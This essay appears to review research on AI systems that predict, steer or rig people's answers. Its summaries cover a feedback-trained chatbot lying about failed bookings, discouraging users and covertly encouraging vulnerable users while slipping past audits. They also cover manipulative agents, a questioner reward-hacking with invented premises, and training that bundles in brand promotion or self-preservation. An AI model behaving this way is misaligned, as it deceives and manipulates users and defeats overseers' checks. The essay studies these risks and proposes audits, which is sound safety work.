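Disclosure might make polls better because pollsters who expect others to check their work take more care. Comparing companies that disclose their methods with those that don't would be a weak test of this, since careful companies are probably more willing to disclose. Disclosure can also fail to expose fabricators, as it did in 2026. Wedgewood answered poll trackers' questions about its staff and methods, and some trackers listed its polls. FiftyPlusOne exposed the company by examining the individual responses and paying for a real survey to compare them with. Access to the data was more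 useful than a description of the method, but AAPOR's code lets members withhold the data for up to a year, by which time most elections are over.

Disclosure helps readers who look at what was disclosed, and few readers of *The Sun* are likely to have looked up YouGov's tables. It did help people who had a reason to read the questionnaires. Scott Wiener and reporters could attack the Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047 because the Chamber had released it, whereas Luntz's critics had only his percentages. Readers benefit in such cases if the criticism reaches the people who saw the headline.

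Sponsors' behaviour is indirect evidence. If people close to Reform deliberately kept their connection out of the newspapers, they presumably expected editors or readers who knew about it to give the polls less weight. Monaghan quotes one of them telling the supposed backer that a poll had given the campaign "massive momentum and public credibility". But the omission might also have come from the weak procedures that JL Partners admits to, and even if it was deliberate, the sponsors may have been wrong to think disclosure would hurt.

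An experiment could measure how disclosure affects readers. Researchers would show one group a headline figure, a second group the same figure with the sponsor's name, and a third the figure with the full question, then ask each group to estimate what the public thinks. They would need to use polls on topics where good independent estimates exist, so they could check whether the extra information made readers' estimates more accurate. If disclosure only made readers trust every poll less, it would leave them no better informed and would penalise honest pollsters along with the others.

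## Experiments with AI systems that predict answers or ask the questions

None of the professional codes covers a sponsor who, before interviewing anyone, tests question wordings on an AI model that simulates respondents. How much this gap matters depends on how well such models predict people, and on whether a machine that predicts people can also steer them. The machine would also need a reason to prefer one answer over another, which its training could unintentionally give it. Researchers have run experiments on each of these issues, but seldom on more than one at a time.

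### Predicting the answers

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict how changing a text changes people's answers, which a sponsor needs to know when searching for a wording. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, which had measured 476 effects on 105,165 people. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90.

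The pollster who tested a hundred wordings in the earlier example needed 10,000 interviews to find one about nine points above the average. If a model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the true results for those wordings, its first choice would be almost 11 points above the average, without any interviews. With a correlation of 0.5, its first choice would be about six points above, and with 0.3, almost four.

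A model would probably do worse than 0.85 at ranking a hundred versions of one question whose results differ by a few points. Hewitt's team drew its effects from experiments on many topics, and it is easier to tell a strong message from a weak one than to rank such similar versions. A sponsor would need the correlation for the narrower task, which could be much lower.

Predicting individuals is a different problem from predicting averages. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models. Most of those experiments were laboratory tasks rather than opinion surveys, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would predict a voter's view of a bill.

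Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how much a model can learn about one person from very little. They paid 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new but similar pairs, with real money at stake. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and two pairs in each set were deliberately easy, so some of the correct predictions were easy to make.

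The two methods differ by less than half a lottery in 13. More strikingly, two earlier choices gave the model as much information as a person's own written account. When an AI system wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so the information could be put into words, but people struggled to do it. People were also poor judges of how well the machine understood them. When asked to pick the agent that would act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance.

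Some people were harder to predict than others. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Standard economic theory says that if both chances are divided by four, the person should still prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Many people switch to the $45. Ellis and Huang included questions of this kind, and the more often people switched, the worse the model predicted their choices, especially from their written instructions. If survey wording works the same way, people whom a slanted question could sway would be harder to identify than people with settled views.

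Still, a questioner could gain from modest accuracy. In the earlier example, four people in ten said yes to only one of the two wordings. If a model picked that wording for them 74% of the time, recorded support would rise from 50% to about 60%. The 74% success rate comes from work on lotteries, and nobody has shown that it carries over to survey wording.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, split 1,000 prompts among 20 people, who chose the best and worst of four chatbot answers to each. GPT-4.1 ranked the same answers. Its top answer matched the person's in 54% of the 993 usable cases, compared with 25% for a random guess, and it ranked the person's best answer above their worst in 75% of cases. Since only one person judged each prompt, we don't know how often two people would have agreed, and we could hardly expect the model to agree with people more often than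 they agree with each other.

A model can forecast the overall result of a survey far better than it forecasts any one respondent's answers. One reason is that its errors about individuals partly cancel out in the average, as long as they don't all lean the same way. The average is enough for a sponsor who wants a headline figure, but an AI system that questions one user at a time has to be right about that user.

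### Steering people with a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of people's choices to train a second system to steer those choices. They first trained a neural network to imitate players of a simple game, using the recorded choices of 484 people. They then trained the second system, the "adversary", against this network, because training it on live players would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online.

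On each round of the game, the player picked the left or the right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each round, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to get the player to choose one particular side as often as possible, but had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each side over the game. Human players chose the target side 70% of the time, and simulated players chose it 76% of the time. Players who responded only to the totals would have split their choices evenly.

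The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It put rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose that side, and used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. For example, some simulated players who tried the other side and won nothing tended to go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other side in the next round, when they would not see it.

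Every reward was genuine, and a count would have shown the same number on each side. A similar problem could arise in an interview that presents the same number of arguments for each side of an issue. If the questioner can tell when a person is paying attention, it can present one side's arguments then and the other side's when the person is distracted.

The steering depended on a good model of the players. An adversary trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, and one trained on that algorithm got simulated humans to choose it 58% of the time. Each was far more effective against the kind of player it was trained on.

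The researchers repeated the exercise with two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The difference is small, but the adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared and received no information about how the player was doing.

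The other task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round a person receives 20 units of money and gives some to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues put an adversary in the partner's role. When they rewarded it for its own earnings, it paid back generously at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. When they changed only the reward, to favor equal earnings, the gap between the two players' earnings narrowed.

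People in these experiments played games for small sums and had no settled preference for the left square beforehand. People with no preference are probably the easiest to steer. But the answers people gave about laws they had never heard of, and the shoppers who got stuck on necklines, suggest that surveys and preference learners often question such people too.

Other experiments have used conversation to steer people. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions about it from a language-model chatbot, and others from a scripted chatbot or a written form. Five of the questions assumed something false, such as that the robbers had come by car. Those who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who filled in the form. Their number of false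 memories had not fallen a week later.

Part of the effect probably came from the chatbot agreeing with people's answers and reinforcing them, as the researchers had instructed, which a printed form cannot do. The researchers could also measure the harm precisely because the video showed what had happened, which is seldom possible with opinions. They had written the misleading questions, though, and the chatbot gained nothing from a wrong answer.

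Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave an AI agent a goal instead of a script. In a randomised trial, 233 people talked with an AI agent about financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to settle a conflict. The researchers compared people's ratings of the options before and after the conversation.

| Agent | Shifted towards a harmful option, financial | Shifted towards a harmful option, emotional |
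|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Told to manipulate | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Told to manipulate, with psychological strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

More than a third of people moved towards a harmful financial option after talking to a neutral agent, so the manipulation accounts for roughly 24 to 27 percentage points of the shift on financial decisions and 29 on emotional ones. Giving the agent established psychological strategies did not increase the shift. The language model could evidently already persuade well enough and, unlike a human sponsor, needed only an instruction to do so and the answer its operator preferred.

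### What adaptive questioners optimise

Researchers who design adaptive questionnaires, which choose each question based on earlier answers, mostly have the opposite aim. They usually judge a question by its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about what people want. The gain is H(a) − E[H(a | θ)], where H(a) is the uncertainty about the answer before asking and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the questioner knew the preferences θ exactly.

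If people answer consistently, the second term is zero. A question that divides people evenly then gives one bit of information, while a question that 95% of people would answer yes gives only 0.29 bits. A questioner seeking information will therefore ask the question whose answer it can't predict. If a sponsor made the same program maximize the expected number of yeses instead of information gain, it would choose the question that 95% would answer yes.

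*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) describes a system that estimates what share of the public would choose each of many products. The system shows people short menus because long ones discourage them from replying. It multiplies each menu's information gain by the estimated chance that people will reply, and picks one with a high score. Fukuda and Inoue tested it in numerical simulations.

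Their mathematics assumes that preferences stay fixed, and that people choose from a short menu in the same proportions as from the full list. If 50% would choose the first of three products, 30% the second and 20% the third, then a menu with only the last two should give 60% and 40%. When both assumptions hold, the system can show any menus without biasing its estimate. The experiments on question order suggest that these assumptions often fail. The estimate would then depend partly on which menus the system showed, even though nobody had designed it to favour any product.

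*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* focuses on individuals instead. Its system, CAPE, learns which preferences go together from complete profiles of other users. For instance, people who like detailed explanations often like worked examples. CAPE asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their profile, which a second model uses to write a suitable answer. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100, CAPE averaged 81. A method that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored between 72 and 82 on the four kinds of task tested.

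Most of the system's information about a user therefore came from other people. The choice of questions mattered even less. When the researchers had CAPE draw its questions at random, the answers scored 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best adaptive strategy. All the users were simulated, and the system chose from a fixed list of 15 topics, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, designers could have questions drawn at random with almost no loss of accuracy, which would leave the system little chance to pick a question for the answer it was likely to get. They would still have to make sure that the list was fair.

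For comparison, the researchers trained other questioners by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The main one learned a routine, asking the same three opening questions of eight users who wanted entirely different things and continuing even when a user expressed no preference.

Another version talked to a more cooperative simulated user and learned to make things up. In the interview the paper prints, every question begins by claiming that the user had already mentioned a preference, such as liking to hear things repeated. The user had not, but played along. The researchers call this reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the training instead of doing the task.

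This is the closest any of these questioners came to a rigged question, because such a false premise would be leading in any survey. But it achieved very little in the printed example, where four of the five replies contained no useful information and the interview missed both of the user's real preferences. The questioner also could not increase its reward by making the user claim a taste for repetition, because the reward depended on how well the final answer matched a profile stored for each simulated user, whatever the user had said. Real people have no stored profile, so a system that learned from them would have to be scored by something they say or do, and it might be able to influence that.

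### When training rewards approval

Developers train chatbots on what people say they like, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this can teach a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process over several rounds.

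In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking fails with an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it hadn't tried to book yet and asked for more details. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in that weather.

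The question about the weather is a leading one, and a small example of a machine using a question to shift what someone wants toward what the machine can deliver. If the user answers no, the chatbot no longer has to explain the failed booking. No sponsor asked for the question and nobody wrote it, but users' ratings rewarded the chatbot for asking it.

The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users instead, which was harder to detect. Push polls avoid outright lies in a similar way, by asking "if you knew" questions. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did not solve the problem either, even when it made up 75% of the total.

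In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use, and the researchers arranged for only 2% of them to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. An auditor who read 30 random conversations would have had a better than even chance of finding nothing wrong.

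When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. An auditor who asked an AI system to explain its choice of questions could therefore get an explanation that appeals to the user's good but doesn't reveal the actual reasons.

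All the users were simulated, and the researchers had told the simulators to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and that trying this on real users would be expensive and in some settings unethical. They point to work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead paid evaluators about answers to factual and programming questions. Users usually reveal more about themselves in conversation than evaluators do, so the model has more to exploit.

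*Alignment Tampering* shows that a learner can also distort what people's judgments teach it without deceiving anyone. Developers usually train a chatbot on human preferences by having people compare two of its answers to the same prompt. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why, and the chatbot being trained wrote both answers.

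Hahm and colleagues built a chatbot to exploit this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the chatbot gave either a helpful answer that kept mentioning AI or a bad one that seldom did. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the best answer contained the word "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%. Training on these preferences raised the share of the chatbot's answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to practically all.

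Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. When the 20 human judges chose the best and worst answers, only the best one contained the word in 36% of cases, and only the worst did in 1.3%. The judges voted honestly for the better answer, but training on their votes also reinforced whatever else came with it, including the word. Ross Perot's question about leadership by example similarly combined separate things.

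The method also strengthened very different bundled features, such as promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, propaganda for militarism and for the superiority of one sex, and a tendency towards self-preservation. The researchers measured this by generating up to 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. They also varied how closely the keyword was tied to quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, the share of kept answers containing it rose from 11% to 33% as the number generated went from one to 16. When answers with and without it were equally good, the share did not rise.

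Replacing the reward model with an unbiased one did not help, because the biased answers really were better. Other remedies made the keyword less common but gave up much of the improvement in quality. With one specialised reward model, the keyword appeared in at most 59% of answers. The resulting chatbot beat the original in 64% of comparisons, while a chatbot trained with less protection won more than 90%. The researchers' own detection method flagged too many harmless prompts to be practical.

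The experiment shows that somebody who controls the starting model, such as a company with a brand to promote, could use honest judges' votes to train the model to promote it. It does not show that a chatbot would develop an interest in the outcome by itself, because the researchers tied the keyword to quality on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a link.

### The experiment that is missing

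To rig its questions, an AI system has to choose them itself, put them to real people, and gain more from one answer than another. Each experiment so far has lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Experiment | Respondents | Who chose the questions | What the system was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, square game | Real | No questions; the system timed the rewards | One particular choice |
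| Chan's robbery interviews | Real | The researchers | Nothing; it followed instructions |
| Sabour and colleagues | Real | No questionnaire; a conversation | A harmful choice, on instruction |
| Fukuda and Inoue | Simulated | The system | Information |
| *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* | Simulated | The system | Information, or a match with a stored profile |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | The system, in conversation | The user's approval |
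| Hahm and colleagues | A language model, checked against 20 people | Fixed; the system supplied the options | A high score from a model of the judges |

None of these papers reports an experiment in which a preference learner chose its questions to get a convenient answer from real people. There is no sign that anyone else has published one, and a company that had run one privately would have little reason to publish it. The evidence that AI systems could do this, and that training would lead them to, is therefore indirect.

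Researchers could run the experiment on something harmless, such as shopping for a sweater. Two questioners would have the same respondent model and the same product range. Researchers would reward one for gaining information and the other for steering people to the sweater with the highest profit. A third group of shoppers would answer no questions. All the shoppers would then buy from the full range with their own money.

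The third group matters because people who are steered to an answer can come to prefer it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mainly when they had no strong preference beforehand. If the researchers followed up only with people the machines had questioned, those who had been steered might sincerely confirm their answers. With about 400 shoppers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who bought the profitable sweater.

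## A formal test for rigged questioning, applied to survey rules

Even without that experiment, we can work out when a preference learner would gain by rigging its questions. Armstrong and colleagues, who gave the example of the child asking its parents about a career, state the conditions mathematically. Their machine can gain by rigging only because it learns its goal while pursuing it. If it finished learning before it started to act, it would have nothing to gain.

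Two earlier blog posts give simpler cases. In *Rigged reward learning*, a household robot can either tidy or cook, and its owner chooses with a switch. The robot gets more reward for cooking, so its best strategy is to set the switch itself or talk the owner into choosing "cook". In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a program runs an online forum and is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to see its private pages. It checks this by asking for a password, so it gets more reward if it tells users the password as it asks for it. The request would then be a leading question because it supplies its own answer, even though nobody intended to write one.

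### The definitions

A history h is the complete record of what the learner did and what it observed, in order. In a survey, the actions are questions and the observations are answers. A learning process ρ gives, for every complete history, the probability P(R | h, ρ) that the learner ends up with goal R. Armstrong and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives every history a score. Scores can be averaged, so goals can be too. The expected goal after history h is

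e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The learner also has a policy π, which is its plan for choosing actions, and beliefs ξ about which of several possible worlds it is in. The process is unriggable if, from every point h_m that the learner might reach, the average

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In other words, whatever the learner plans to ask, it must expect to end up with the same goal on average. If some plan shifts that average, the process is riggable.

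*Learning and manipulating learning* explains the condition with a tossed coin that is hidden from view. A learner that looks at the coin becomes certain of heads or tails, but beforehand it expects each equally, so its average belief in heads stays at 50%. If the learner can set the coin to heads before looking, it will see heads every time, so it decides the answer instead of finding it out.

Uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. There must be a rule η that gives the right goal, or the odds of each goal, for every possible world μ, whatever the learner does. The learner's own conclusions must then follow from that rule and its beliefs about which world it is in:

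P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

If a learning process is uninfluenceable, questions can help the learner find out which world it is in, but they can't change the goal that goes with that world. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The child's case can be any of these, depending on what the child believes before asking. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer.

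| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

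In the second row the child has no reason to prefer asking either parent. But if the mother happens to favour banking and the father medicine, the child still influences its career by choosing whom to ask, even though it can't tell which choice leads to which career. No rule η could name the right career for that world, because it would have to be banking if the child asked the mother and medicine if it asked the father.

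Whether a process is riggable therefore depends on what the learner can predict. Suppose the child in the second row overhears its parents and learns what each would say. It can then get banking unless both would say doctor, which happens in one case out of four, so its expected reward rises from 5.5 to 7.75. The definition requires the average to be the same from every point the learner might reach, including just after it has overheard them, so a process that allows overhearing is riggable from the start. A respondent model gives a questioner the same advantage, because it predicts the answers each version of a question would get before anyone has answered it.

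### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an unriggable process is not always a good one. A coin toss decides whether the learner plays white or black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal is for the other side to win. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the learner swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the learner swaps the goals and then plays to lose.

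A questioner that expects as many people to say yes as no could swap the two columns of the answer sheet before the interviews. It would then record every answer wrongly, but the expected share of yes answers would still be half, so a check that looked only at averages would not detect the swap.

If the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected goal after every history, and so the same best behaviour. But the counterpart's goals can be strange. For the child in the second row, the right goal in a world where both parents say banker is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. In a world where they disagree, it is half of each reward. Once the mother has said banker, these two goals average out to the banker's reward, as they should, though neither describes what a parent meant.

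A riggable process can lead the learner to accept a sure loss. In the last row of the table, suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career it takes up. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 points that way and only 1 by asking the father. Yet asking her is the worse action for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable learner would for some choice of rewards for its goals.

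### A goal fixed by questions the learner did not choose

Their remedy ties the goal to an inquiry that the learner does not control. Suppose someone tells a machine to pursue the goal that will be in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can write the goal itself. If the instruction is to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the machine on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. To apply this, the designers choose a default policy, and the goal in each world becomes whatever that policy would have led the learner to conclude:

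P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

They tested this on a simulated grid of twelve squares. The father stood one step west of the start and the mother two steps east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Money was worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor. A learner that had asked nobody counted as half of each. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. For each set of beliefs, they trained a standard learner and a counterfactual one by trial and error, a thousand times each.

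| What the parents would say | What the standard learner did | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Went to the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any of the four combinations, equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
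| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walked to the mother to collect an answer it could already predict, because only her spoken answer counted. In the second row, it could predict that either parent would say doctor, and its own score was higher if it never asked. The Tobacco Institute made a similar choice when it declined to study how children saw smoking because it doubted it would like the results.

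The counterfactual learner avoided both mistakes, but only because the designers had decided that the mother's answer counted. The remedy stops the learner from choosing its source, but gives no reason to think the mother was a better source than the father. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because the chance to correct a mistaken goal is one of the main reasons to keep people involved while a machine is learning.

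### A learner with Sir Humphrey's questionnaires

Sir Humphrey's two questionnaires on national service illustrate how the definition applies to a survey. Suppose a learner will work for whatever policy people say they want. It earns 10 if the recorded answer is "favour", 1 if it is "oppose" and 0 if the person is undecided. These invented payoffs are the same as the child's. The learner may use either questionnaire and expects people to answer as they did in the Ipsos experiment.

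If the learner acts on one person's answer, the first questionnaire is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.38 × 1 = 4.88, and the second 0.34 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 3.88. (Ipsos also published the counts behind these rounded percentages, which give 4.84 and 3.92.) The learner's chance of ending up with the higher-reward goal depends on which questionnaire it picks, so the process is riggable. The learner gains by picking the first questionnaire, whether the lead-in questions or the reversed final question caused the difference.

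An extra point from one respondent is a modest gain, but the gain becomes much larger if the learner questions many people and acts on the more common answer. The table shows how often "favour" would beat "oppose" if each person answered independently with the probabilities Ipsos found.

| People questioned | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 25% |
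| 100 | 74% | 6% |
| 1,079 | 99% | Less than one in a million |

With 1,079 people, the size of each Ipsos group, the learner expects about 9.9 from the first questionnaire and 1 from the second. The shift in each person's answer is still about 11 points. But luck often decides which answer comes out ahead in a small sample, and it matters much less in a large one, so the learner can choose the outcome almost with certainty by choosing the questionnaire. A large sample, which pollsters rightly treat as a mark of quality, gives the questioner more control here.

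This happens because the two questionnaires produce opposite majorities. If one had produced 70% in favour and the other 59%, "favour" would have won either way, and a learner that acted on the majority would have gained nothing by choosing between them. A learner that acted on each person's answer separately would still have gained. A majority rule therefore prevents small shifts in wording from changing the outcome unless opinion is closely divided.

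### Can a single learner rig itself?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in the comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. It concerned machines that start out uncertain about one fixed goal, which the person they help is assumed to know, and try to serve it. Such a machine has a single set of beliefs, and by the rules of probability it can't expect its own actions to push those beliefs in a chosen direction. If it could predict that the first questionnaire adds ten points to "favour" regardless of what people want, it would subtract them when it read the answers.

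On this view, rigging requires one part that chooses the actions and another that draws the conclusions, and the first must be able to predict something the second can't. The national-service learner fits because it uses Ipsos's figures to pick the questionnaire, then takes the answers at face value.

Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a machine can't infer people's preferences from facts about them without assumptions linking what they say or do to what they want. If those assumptions are wrong, careful updating won't help. A machine might start with even odds that people want cake or death, then update "according to what the programmer says". The machine can influence what the programmer says, even though this looks like ordinary learning. Armstrong also described a machine that is allowed to operate only if the patient consents.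 It has a reason to argue the patient into consenting even if it is certain of its goal.

Shah and Armstrong largely agreed in the end. Shah said that his point was only about rigging when the goal is fixed from the start, and Armstrong accepted that a process beyond the machine's influence can't be rigged. To subtract the leading questions' effect from the 45% and the 34%, a machine would need to know what people think of national service apart from any question about it. The Ipsos experiment did not include a neutral question, and if Zaller and Feldman are right that the question helps to form the opinion, there may be no such figure.

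Shah's condition is still useful for judging survey rules because it focuses on whether the party choosing the question can predict more than the party checking it.

### Seven survey rules

Most survey rules assume a human sponsor who has a few wordings in mind and can only guess how well each will work. The table applies each rule to the national-service learner. In the last column, the learner has tested many wordings on a respondent model, kept the best one, and shows nobody the others.

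| Rule | Effect on the choice between two known questionnaires | After a private search on a respondent model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the wording | Makes the choice visible to readers who can think of the alternative | Fails |
| Fix the questionnaire in advance | Removes the power to rig if somebody without a stake does the fixing | Fails if the learner does the fixing |
| Balance the arguments | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain, but the learner can search among balanced versions |
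| Assign versions at random | Removes the power to rig, and makes the gap visible | Fails if the learner wrote the versions |
| Draft with an opponent | Removes the slants that the opponent can recognise | Fails unless the opponent can predict answers as well |
| Keep interviewers ignorant of the sponsor's wish | Removes the interviewer's power, not the author's | Fails |
| Ban disguise | Neither removes the power nor makes it visible | Fails |

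Ipsos notes that Sir Humphrey's version of the trick would break the British Polling Council's rules because it depends on hiding the lead-in questions. A learner that obeyed those rules would publish all five questions in order and still expect 4.88. Publishing the questions works when readers can recognise a slant, as they could in the Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047. But even experienced people misjudge which words matter. The word "illegally" looks loaded but made little or no difference in the test that YouGov reported, and some words that look neutral may make a large difference. A wording found by a search might therefore look fair, and readers could see how it was chosen only if the learner also published the versions it rejected and the results it predicted for them.

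Fixing the questionnaire in advance comes closest to the counterfactual remedy. If an outsider chooses it, the learner's goal then depends on how these people would answer that questionnaire, and it can't do better by asking differently. Fixing it early doesn't help if the learner chooses it, since the learner could use a model to pick the first questionnaire and then register it. The rule must also fix whom to ask and how many times, since a learner that can ask again may stop at the first yes. And it has to keep the learner away from the respondents beforehand, because a chat about teenage crime the previous evening could have the same effect as a lead-in question.

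Requiring balanced arguments narrows the range of possible results. If balance halved the spread in the earlier example of a hundred wordings, the most favorable wording would still score about six points above the average, which is enough to decide a close issue. Having the same number of arguments on each side doesn't rule out steering either, since the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' game steered players while allotting the same number of rewards to both squares.

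With random assignment, the learner would have had to give each of Ipsos's 2,158 respondents one of the two questionnaires by lot and count all the answers. It would then have recorded 852 people in favour and 933 opposed, whatever it stood to gain. That total mixes answers to two different questions, so it is no truer than either half. But the learner can't choose it, and readers who saw the gap between the halves would know not to trust a narrow lead. Of the seven rules, only this one both takes the choice of questionnaire away from the learner and shows how much that choice affects the result. However, a learner that wrote both versions could make them lean the same way, and the small gap between them would look reassuring.

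An opponent who helps to draft the questions can object only to what he notices, as was the case for Dean Ball when he worked on AIPI's poll. Against a learner with a respondent model, he would be like Shah's less informed part, approving wordings whose effects he couldn't predict. He would do better with a model of his own. Each side could then search for its most favourable wording, and respondents could be randomly assigned to one or the other. The two biases would roughly cancel if both sides searched equally well.

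An interviewer who knew nothing of Sir Humphrey's aims could read out his first set of questions and still record 45% in favour, so keeping interviewers ignorant of what the sponsor wants does not constrain whoever writes the questions. Developers of an AI system could go further by using one program to ask the questions and another to act on the answers. In training, they would reward the first program only for reducing uncertainty, and not for any reward the second later received. This would remove the first program's reason to rig the questions, provided that the second could not edit them or influence how the first was trained.

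Rules against disguise address a different wrong from rigging. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. Complete openness would end manipulation in this sense, but rigging could continue, because the child can tell its mother exactly why it is asking her and still become a banker. Openness helps against rigging only if it changes the answers. People who hear that a questioner earns ten times more from "favour" than from "oppose" might discount the lead-in questions, but the Ipsos experiment did not test this.

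### Where the comparison with pollsters breaks down

Professional codes look for intent, but a learner may settle on the first questionnaire only because training strengthened whatever behaviour earned the most reward. Armstrong observes that, by such a machine's own assumptions, it would be satisfying people's preferences, not rigging the process. The formal test avoids this problem because it depends on what the learner could gain, not on what anyone intended.

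The test also suggests an audit that nobody could carry out on a human sponsor. Auditors could copy the learner, swap its payoffs and run it again on the same simulated respondents. If the payoffs were 10 for "oppose" and 1 for "favour", the national-service learner's expected payoff would be 4.25 from the first questionnaire and 5.14 from the second, so it would switch to the second. Recorded support would drop from 45% to 34% even though public opinion had not changed. A learner whose recorded answers changed with its payoffs in this way would be rigging them. A learner that passed might still rig answers from real people, who could have weaknesses that the simulated ones lack.

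Pollsters also ask many people the same question, so they can use a split ballot to measure the effect of the wording. An interview with one person has no second group for comparison. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* notes that advertisers have to appeal to a broad audience, while a system that has learned one user's values can pick the framing most likely to work on that user.

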